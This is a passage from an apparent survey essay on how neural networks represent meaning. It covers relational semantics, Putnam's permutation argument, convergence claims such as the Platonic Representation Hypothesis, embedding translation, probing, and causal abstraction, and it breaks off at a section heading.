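Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, with three neurons in the middle layer. Each comparison involved 196,251 distances. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those involving the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, the middle layer had between three and ten neurons. The correlation between networks of different sizes averaged 0.93 if they had the same encoding, but it was only about 0.3 between the real and sequential encodings. Laakso and Cottrell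 think shorter training was the likely cause.

The low figure matters because only the sequential encoding differed greatly from the others before training. The real and gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the number of neurons makes little difference, but weaker evidence that very different senses lead to the same relations.

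Churchland called the result "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness. Similar neural states need not have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who give "rock" the same position for hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are livelier than turtles. The two people hardly have the same concept of a rock, even though they agree on the three dimensions they share.

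Laakso and Cottrell's method would probably register this difference, since the belief about animacy would change the distances between "rock" and other concepts. But we couldn't tell from a lower correlation whether the two people have different concepts or the same concept and different beliefs. Francisco Calvo Garzón argued in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003) that the method does not solve this problem of background knowledge. The experiments with colour networks could not have tested this, because all the networks learned the same five labels for the same samples.

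### Four points on a square

Even if the distances among representations perfectly match the distances among concepts, they may not determine which representation stands for which concept. Suppose a network represents the compass directions as the corners of a square, with north at (0, 0), east at (1, 0), south at (1, 1) and west at (0, 1). Neighbouring directions are 1 apart and opposite directions are 1.41 apart. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four corners. Four rotations (including the one that changes nothing) and four reflections preserve every distance between names, so any corner could be north based on the distances alone.

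Now move south to (2, 1). The distances become:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| North and east | 1 |
| North and west | 1 |
| East and south | 1.41 |
| East and west | 1.41 |
| South and west | 2 |
| North and south | 2.24 |

South is the only direction in both of the longest pairs. West must then be the point 2 away from it, north the point 2.24 away, and east the remaining point, so only the original labelling still fits. Moving south to (2, 2) instead would not have worked, because one could still swap east and west without changing any distance.

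Labels from outside can also remove the ambiguity. If someone marks north on the original square, only the swap of east and west remains possible, and marking east rules that out too. Language models may need similarly few labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that matched colour names to numerical colour codes. The model then produced good codes for other colour names. It also learned spatial terms from a few examples in a grid made of text characters, even when the whole grid was rotated. The rotated grids are the better test because ordinary text rarely uses "north" for any other direction. Piantadosi and Hill take such results to suggest that the models already have the right relations and need only a few examples to connect those relations to the world.

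### Identifying digits from relations alone

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) gives a way to measure how much relations narrow down the possible meanings in an actual network. The motivation comes from the study of consciousness. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the decoder, but a brain state in which someone sees a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig defines ambiguity as the conditional entropy H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains when one knows the representation R. Ambiguity is zero if only one interpretation is possible, and log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if there are ten equally likely interpretations.

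The networks recognised handwritten digits and had one output neuron for each digit. Lässig shuffled these ten neurons and computed the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair, so the relations were between neurons, not activations. Lässig averaged the similarities from five networks with known labels to make a reference table. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and chose the one that best matched the reference.

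This identified every digit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Both types of network recognised digits about equally well, so good performance does not guarantee that the relations among a network's representations identify its concepts.

The symmetry problem appeared when Lässig used only two output neurons. Accuracy fell to chance level, 50%, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. With more neurons, accuracy rose relative to chance. A transformer that learned to identify digits from the similarity tables reached about 75% on dropout networks, but it did much worse when it received only the similarities that involved the neuron in question. This supports the relational view's claim that one needs the whole system to interpret any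 part of it.

But the perfect score does not mean that the relations rule out all other meanings. The method chose among ten digits and relied on labelled networks that had learned the same task. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity within a context, which includes the dataset and the kind of network, but points out that some of this context is recoverable. A classifier could tell from the similarities alone, with 99.8% accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. However, this classifier also had to learn from networks whose datasets were known, and it chose between only two options.

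### Newman and Putnam

The points of an asymmetric structure can be matched to those of a given copy in only one way. An older objection is that one can find copies everywhere. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science tells us only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related but not what the parts or the relations are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all. In mathematics, a relation is a set of pairs (or longer lists), so any large enough collection of things has any structure one likes.

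For example, a spoon, Belgium, the Moon and last Tuesday can stand for north, east, south and west if the "distances" between them are copied from the table above. The spoon and the Moon are then 2.24 apart, and the four things match the lopsided square perfectly. The claim that a network's activations mirror some structure in the world is therefore trivial unless one restricts which relations count.

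Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that the truth of all our sentences doesn't determine what a word such as "cat" refers to. A simple version pairs every cat with a cherry and every mat with a tree. "Cat" is then reinterpreted to refer to the cherries, "mat" to the trees, and "is on" to a relation that holds between two things when the first one's partner is on the second one's partner. "A cat is on a mat" is still true in the same situations as before. One can reinterpret a whole language in this way and keep every true sentence true and every valid inference valid.

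The argument threatens conceptual role semantics if roles consist only of relations among concepts. One reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this theory of reference is just more sentences, which one can reinterpret like all the others. Many philosophers object that the causal connection itself is supposed to fix the reference, whether or not anyone describes it. But the causal reply relies on connections to the world as well as relations among concepts.

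### Relations that the system uses

Defenders of structural accounts mostly accept that a matching structure is not enough to fix what a representation means. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes broad agreement that the system must also exploit the match, and divides this condition into two parts.

A relation among a system's internal states can represent something only if it affects what the system does. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror some relation in the world. The colours don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to them. But differences between activations can affect a language model's output. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding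 it during other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

A match between the relations among representations and the relations among things in the world can fix what the representations mean only if it also explains why the system succeeds at its tasks. The distances between activations in a frog's brain could happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies, so the activations would not represent the asteroids.

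This answers Newman's objection, but only by going beyond relations inside the network, since success depends on the network's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to give true answers, but right if its task is to predict text, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

Researchers may be able to test which structure a model uses. Text probably links Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with their capitals, so patterns of word use differ from the facts about capitals. Williams suggests shifting the activations in a layer towards one pattern or the other and measuring which change improves the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this when they pushed the activations for cities away from the true latitude and longitude,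 as estimated by a probe. The models became clearly worse at naming the country. But the researchers made no comparison with patterns of word use, so the models may have relied on those instead.

### Causes, functions and mixtures of both

Causal theories explain a state's content by what causes the state. In a simple version, a state represents dogs because dogs cause it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why Fodor thought this was not enough. A horse seen in poor light may cause the same state. The state could then represent "dog" and be mistaken about the horse, or represent "dog or horse" and be right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the causes alone don't settle which description is correct. The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars raises the same difficulty. Fodor's solution was that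 the state represents dogs because horses cause it only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if horses didn't.

Teleological theories, defended by Ruth Millikan and others, hold instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating or helping the system respond to. In animals, this function comes from evolution. A state that evolved to detect dogs misrepresents a horse that triggers it. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a well-known problem for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of a man. The copy behaves just like him, but it has no evolutionary history, so its states would represent nothing. A network whose random initial weights happened to equal those of a trained network would also lack the relevant history. If history fixes content, examining the weights and activations could never reveal how the two networks differ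 in what they represent.

In Shea's theory, both correlations and structural matches can give a state its content, provided that the system uses them to perform its functions. Those functions can come from learning as well as evolution, so Swampman would have no settled contents at first but would acquire them by interacting with the world. The theory is therefore easier to apply to neural networks, which have no evolutionary history but learn from feedback.

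Landau and Keren use these theories to assess recent claims that large networks converge on the same representation of reality. They argue that a pattern of similarities between inputs, even one shared by two networks, doesn't determine what either network represents or when it is mistaken. They recommend studying what later parts of a network do with an activation. The swap of "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one such experiment, though it did not show whether the activation was about the animal or about how people use the word.

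### What a text-only model could represent

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model trained only on text already has meanings, though poorer ones than people have. They think images or a body would add to its concepts, as chemistry added to the concept of water.

On a causal theory, it matters that the model's "dog" activation responds to the word and never directly to a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indirect connection is enough. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned the word from others. A language model could be connected to dogs in the same way, through people's use of the word. Williams sees a difficulty, because people often use words when the things they name are absent, imaginary or long gone, which weakens the correlation between the word and the thing.

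The teleological part of the question depends on training. Next-token prediction rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the answers, partly for truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives a model the function of making true statements, so that false ones count as misrepresentation. Williams agrees that such feedback matters, but adds that a model trained only to predict text might also represent the world as a step towards its predictions. One weakness of the argument from feedback is that people can reward only what seems true to them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the link between representations and things in the world is what needs explaining, but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

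Adding images would not settle what a model's representations mean either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. Its "dog" activation would be richly connected to sights and sounds, but the model, like a language model, would only have received data that people had produced.

These theories also disagree about what a global mapping would need besides the activation. On the relational view, it would need the network's other activations, all of which the trained weights determine. If content also depends on function, the mapping would need the training history as well. Fine-tuning could then change a direction's content from "the city that people usually name as Poland's capital" to "Poland's capital" even if the direction stayed the same.

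## Do different networks arrive at the same relations?

If an activation gets its meaning partly from its relations to other activations, and separately trained networks end up with the same relations, then a mapping to concepts that works for one network could work for others after a translation. Laakso and Cottrell found similar distances between activations in small networks that classified colours, but all the networks had learned the same five labels. Since 2024, researchers have compared much larger networks, some of which process only text and others only images.

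### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks with different tasks, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are like two shadows of the same thing, and the hypothesis is that better networks recover more of the reality behind them.

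One reason to expect this is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. Their argument concerns contrastive learners, networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best solution gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product is, up to a constant,

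log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs and leashes each appear in 1% of moments and appear together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance. A network that encodes the natural log of this ratio as the dot product of the two concepts' vectors would learn a value of about 3.9. The frequencies are the same for pictures and descriptions, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions should learn the same dot products, even if their coordinates differ.

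Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. It is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions mention everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore expect that the amount of information two kinds of input share will limit how similar their representations can become.

### Two ways to compare relations

To test the hypothesis, one gives two networks the same n items and compares the relations among the resulting vectors. The measure that Huh and colleagues mainly used is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item i, it takes the k closest items in network A and the k closest in network B, and counts how many are on both lists:

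mutual nearest neighbours = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of items instead. One subtracts each network's average vector, then computes the dot product of every pair of items, which gives a table K for network A and a table L for network B. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

Both measures reach 1 for perfect agreement, and rotating or evenly stretching either space changes neither. They can still give very different results. Suppose two networks represent each of six words by a single number:

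| | dog | cat | car | bus | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the neighbour score is 1 because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. CKA is only 0.25 because the vehicles lie between the animals and the flowers in network A, while the flowers lie in the middle in network B.

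Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to image networks. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the image networks represented as similar. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. CKA had shown a very weak trend in their early tests. They considered it too strict for their purpose because it also measures exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

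### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide and deep networks can look alike even if they have nothing in common. Let the two networks' vectors have d_x and d_y dimensions. The top of the CKA fraction is proportional to the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one network and every coordinate of the other. If the networks are unrelated, each true covariance is zero, but an estimate from n items is slightly off. For uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the expected squared error is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x d_y pairs of coordinates, so the expected sum is

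d_x d_y / (n − 1)

For two unrelated networks with 100 dimensions each and 1,001 items, this sum is 10. The sum for a network compared with itself is about 110, so the unrelated networks have a CKA of about 0.09. With 4,000 dimensions each, their CKA is about 0.8. The effect is smaller in real activations because their coordinates are correlated, but wider networks still tend to score higher even when their representations are no more similar.

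Neighbour scores hardly have this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected score is about 1%, regardless of width.

Depth inflates scores on both measures because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances for a high score, and deeper networks give more.

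The correction is to find out what score the same two networks would get by chance:

1. Shuffle the pairing, so that each picture goes with a random caption.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle for all of them, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Set the real score to zero if it is below the threshold. Otherwise, rescale it so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays 1.

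For example, a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close items showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on exact distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

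Shuffling can't show whether training produced the similarity. Two untrained transformers may have similar activations just because they have similar architectures and read the same sentences. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Among the trained models, similarity was highest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. These results are a serious problem for claims that language models converge, but they matter less for comparisons of text with images, where the two networks receive different inputs.

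### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, whereas CKA is a global measure that depends on them. Their own design separates scale from distance:

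| | Ignoring distances | Requiring similar distances |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by how well their distances match |
| Global | Shared links in a spanning tree | Shared links, weighted by how well their lengths match |

The global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all items. To build it, one goes through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. In network A of the example, this links the three natural pairs, then cat to car and bus to rose. In network B, the last two links are cat to rose and tulip to car. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

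On the same 204 pairs of models, the spanning-tree score stayed above chance after correction and generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that relational structure converges globally too. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, which probably explains part of the high correlation. In the example, all three shared links are local, and the links between groups differ across the networks.

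To bring in distances, they weighted each shared link by

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands a closer match. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network as in the other counts half. At τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1% reduces its weight to 0.37. The local and global scores kept 86% and 83% of their original values at τ = 1, but only about 6% each at τ = 0.01.

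Some decline was inevitable, since a smaller τ can only lower the weights. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. The scores at τ = 1 are roughly what we would expect if shared links differed in length by 17–20%, so the distances agree approximately. You and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text. If they are right, the main contrast is between relations and precise distances, and scale matters less than Gröger and colleagues thought.

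### Do the neighbours match in detail?

Both of these studies used the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the original one. In such a small collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the pictures and may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the neighbour score between the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still about 800 times the chance level, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbours differed.

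In a large collection, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may be a different car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car in another pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they don't match. Larger collections make the test harder for any two networks, yet scores for pairs of language models and pairs of image networks stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues let k grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between text and images stayed stable too. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was agreement about broad categories. The objection applies equally to the spanning trees.

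Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures in 1,000 categories. Agreement between text and image networks rose until the descriptions had 100–250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image networks. Most of what text and images shared lay in three main directions of variation. The trend with model quality also weakened, as recent language models were less similar to DINOv2 than the original trend predicted from their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

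The measured agreement between networks depends on which items are compared, as well as how many. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much image networks agree about each picture, and uses this to select pictures that raise or lower the agreement between image and language networks. A single score for two networks therefore applies only to the items used. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. The results so far support the view that text and image networks share broad categories, and that networks with the same kind of input agree in much finer detail.

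### Translating with shared examples

A more practical test is to translate one network's vectors into another's. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each item by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

r(x) = (cos(e_x, e_a₁), cos(e_x, e_a₂), …)

Here e_x is the network's embedding of the item, and the other vectors are its embeddings of the anchors. Suppose the anchors are "dog" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1), and a new item lies at (0.6, 0.8). Its cosines with the two anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, so its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). A second network has the same space rotated counterclockwise by 90 degrees and scaled by two, so the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the item is at (−1.6, 1.2). The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8, so the relative representation is the same.

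The method assumes that networks differ only by changes that preserve angles. Identical outputs don't guarantee this, so whether the method works depends on what training happens to produce. Moschella and colleagues tested it on two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 anchors and about 20,000 words. In the original coordinates, a word's vector in one set was never near its vector in the other. In relative coordinates, the closest match was usually the same word. The words' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped much less, averaging 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

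They also joined parts of different networks without further training, which is known as zero-shot stitching. One part, the encoder, turned Amazon reviews into embeddings, and another, the classifier, used the embeddings to predict whether a review was positive. A classifier trained on English reviews scored 90 out of 100 with its own English encoder, 83 with a Spanish encoder and 66 with a Japanese one. Without relative coordinates, it scored 44 with the Spanish encoder. Results were worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of pictures, one classifier's score fell from 79 to 31 when it received embeddings from an encoder with a different architecture.

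Using anchors requires knowing which items correspond in the two networks, so *Relative representations* shows that a few hundred known matches can be enough to find thousands of others, at least for similar networks.

### Translating without any matches

If the relations are distinctive enough, even the anchors may be unnecessary. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built dictionaries between languages, including English and Chinese, by aligning separately trained word embeddings without known translations. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) explains that if two sets of embeddings had exactly the same geometry, their tables of cosine similarities would be identical except for the order of the rows and columns. Finding the right order would then translate the words, provided the geometry had no symmetries.

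Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended this to embeddings of whole passages, in a method called vec2vec. It needs a collection of embeddings from each of two encoders, but the collections can come from entirely different texts. An input adapter for each encoder and a shared network turn its embeddings into a common representation, and an output adapter turns this into an embedding for either encoder. Training combines several requirements:

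- A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible. The same applies to the common representations.
- An embedding that passes through the common representation and returns to its own space should stay the same.
- So should an embedding that goes to the other space and back.
- The dot products between pairs of embeddings should survive translation.

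The discriminator alone would not be enough, because it checks only whether the translations look realistic as a group. A translator could turn passages about dogs into passages about cars and still produce a realistic collection. Preserving dot products makes such swaps harder, because dogs and cars relate differently to everything else.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, then checked whether each translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Between encoders built on different base models, it was in 82–100% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. On tweets, the success rate was 53–100%. When they removed any one of the dot-product requirement, the translation to the other space and back, or the discriminator for the common representation, the success rate for one pair of encoders fell from 91% to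 zero.

The failures show how much the method depends on favourable conditions:

| Condition | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Medical records, encoders with different base models | 1–60% |
| From text encoders to CLIP, a model of both text and images | 0–35% |
| From CLIP to text encoders | 0–72% |
| Only 10,000 embeddings from one encoder | 1% |
| Only 50,000 embeddings from one encoder | 81% |

Training was also unstable. For two unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, and the main results come from the best of several runs. Someone without matched data would need another way to identify the successful runs.

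Jha and colleagues treat their results as support for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis, which covers networks with the same objective and the same kind of input. This fits the finding that language models agree with one another far better than with image networks. Koepke and colleagues mention simpler translators from later work, including a linear version of vec2vec and an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) that Gupta and colleagues used in 2026 to translate between separately trained image-and-text models. Koepke and colleagues caution that such studies use restricted settings. For instance, one study that matched images with words without any pairs used collections with only 100 categories.

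### From translation to concepts

If researchers had a mapping from encoder B's embeddings to concepts, they could apply it to encoder A by first translating A's embeddings into B's, much as they can convert activations after a change of coordinates. This would save them much of the work of interpreting each new network.

Jha and colleagues tested something close to this by embedding the names of topics or diseases with encoder B and finding the names closest to each translated embedding from A. For tweets, the closest name was a correct topic in 24–37% of cases when the encoders had different base models, about the same as when a single encoder embedded both tweets and names (24–34%). Translation preserved specific diagnoses much less well than broad topics. For medical records, the ten closest names included a correct disease in 9–36% of cases, compared with 76–100% for a single encoder.

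High matching scores may hide such losses. Most of the 8,192 candidates in the main test were about different subjects, so a translated embedding could still be closest to the right passage after losing some details. Medical records are more alike, which may be one reason for their low scores, besides their unfamiliar vocabulary. A researcher who wants to translate a concept such as "this statement is true" would have to test that concept directly.

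A translator between two networks also doesn't reveal which concepts either network has, because the relations they share may not determine what either represents. Landau and Keren suggest a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks share a statistical model of whatever generates their data. That model could be the same in every network and still use different categories from the ones people use.

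The embeddings in these experiments are also an easier case than most activations. Their encoders learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, whereas some activations in a language model may matter only for a later step of the computation.

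## If any function may serve as the mapping, does one always exist?

A global mapping is a function from activations to concepts, and nothing so far has limited how complicated this function may be. A limit matters because a very flexible function can perform computations that the network itself does not. Researchers first met this problem with probes, then met a harder form of it when they began to test mappings by changing activations.

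### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe for parts of speech takes a word's activation and predicts whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe is right 97% of the time, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised the usual part of speech of each word. A flexible probe could do this because the activation also identifies the word it came from.

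Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check for this. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these tags in training, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were:

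| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have achieved its score mostly by memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

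Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding information and learning the task. They measure what activations R reveal about tags T by mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A network computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption, the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence. On this view, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the information present. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need to define what it means for information to be easy to extract.

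Their argument also implies that a global mapping exists, but only in a trivial sense. One could recover the sentence from the activations and then list the concepts a person would find in it. This function would work for every input, even if the network were untrained, but it would describe the sentences rather than the network.

Control tasks have a related weakness, because activations that clearly identify each word also make random tags easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can contribute to success on random tags. It tested a probe that reached 74% accuracy on them, although other tests indicated that this probe was the least likely to learn a task by itself.

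### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

Since a probe cannot show that a network uses what the probe finds, many researchers now rely on interventions. Causal abstraction is a match between a network and a simpler algorithm under which interventions on both have the same effects. A small example is the task of comparing two pairs of symbols and answering "yes" if both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

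1. Let L be whether the first pair matches.
2. Let R be whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if L and R are the same.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for this task. In a simplified version, the symbols are zeros and ones. The network computes p, which is 1 if the symbols in the first pair differ and 0 if they match, and computes q the same way for the second pair. It answers "yes" if p = q.

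An interchange intervention tests whether p plays the role of L by copying part of an activation from one input (the source) into the run on another (the base). Suppose the base is a matching pair followed by a differing pair, so p = 0, q = 1 and the answer is "no". The source is a differing pair followed by a matching one, so p = 1 and q = 0. If the algorithm runs on the base but takes L from the source, both pairs count as different and the answer becomes "yes". Copying p from the source gives the network p = 1 and q = 1, so it also answers "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

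Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose the two neurons hold s = 0.71(p + q) and t = 0.71(q − p), which is the same information rotated by 45 degrees. The base is now (0.71, 0.71), the source is (0.71, −0.71), and the network answers "yes" if t = 0. Copying either neuron, or both, leaves the answer at "no". But rotating the activations back, copying p and rotating forward again changes the neurons to (1.41, 0) and the answer to "yes".

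The rotation here is an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. It has to be invertible so that one can return to the network's own coordinates after the swap. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. Freeze the network's weights, pick a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates will stand for the variable.
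2. Pick a base and a source, and work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more likely, and repeat with other pairs.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that training did not use.

Geiger and colleagues report that this worked for a network trained to compare pairs. No grouping of its neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation of their activations did. Researchers also apply the method to language models. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it on the residual stream to look for the variables behind a model's choice of pronouns.

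### Why an unrestricted map always works

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible function may serve as the map, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them, as with texts and digital images.
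- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. With zeros and ones as symbols, the task of comparing two pairs has 16 possible inputs. We can number these inputs and map the activation for input 5 to (5, 5), the activation for input 9 to (9, 9), and so on. The first coordinate can then stand for L, because an input's number determines whether its first pair matches.

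Copying this coordinate from input 9 into input 5 gives (9, 5), which no input produces, so the map can still send this point anywhere. The algorithm specifies the right answer, which uses L from input 9 and R from input 5. We can therefore choose an unused activation from which the rest of the network gives that answer, and assign it to (9, 5). Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so we can do this for all 240 mixed pairs, and every swap then succeeds. The argument also works for the infinite list of possible texts, provided activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.

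This construction does not depend on how the network solves the task. The proof would also work for an algorithm that computes L but never R. The map's designer builds the algorithm's answers into the map, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into outputs.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, almost any object implements almost any computation. Like Newman's objection to purely structural knowledge, these arguments depend on the freedom to choose any mapping. Philosophers such as David Chalmers had replied that a real implementation must also match the computation's causal structure. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

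### Matching networks that cannot do the task

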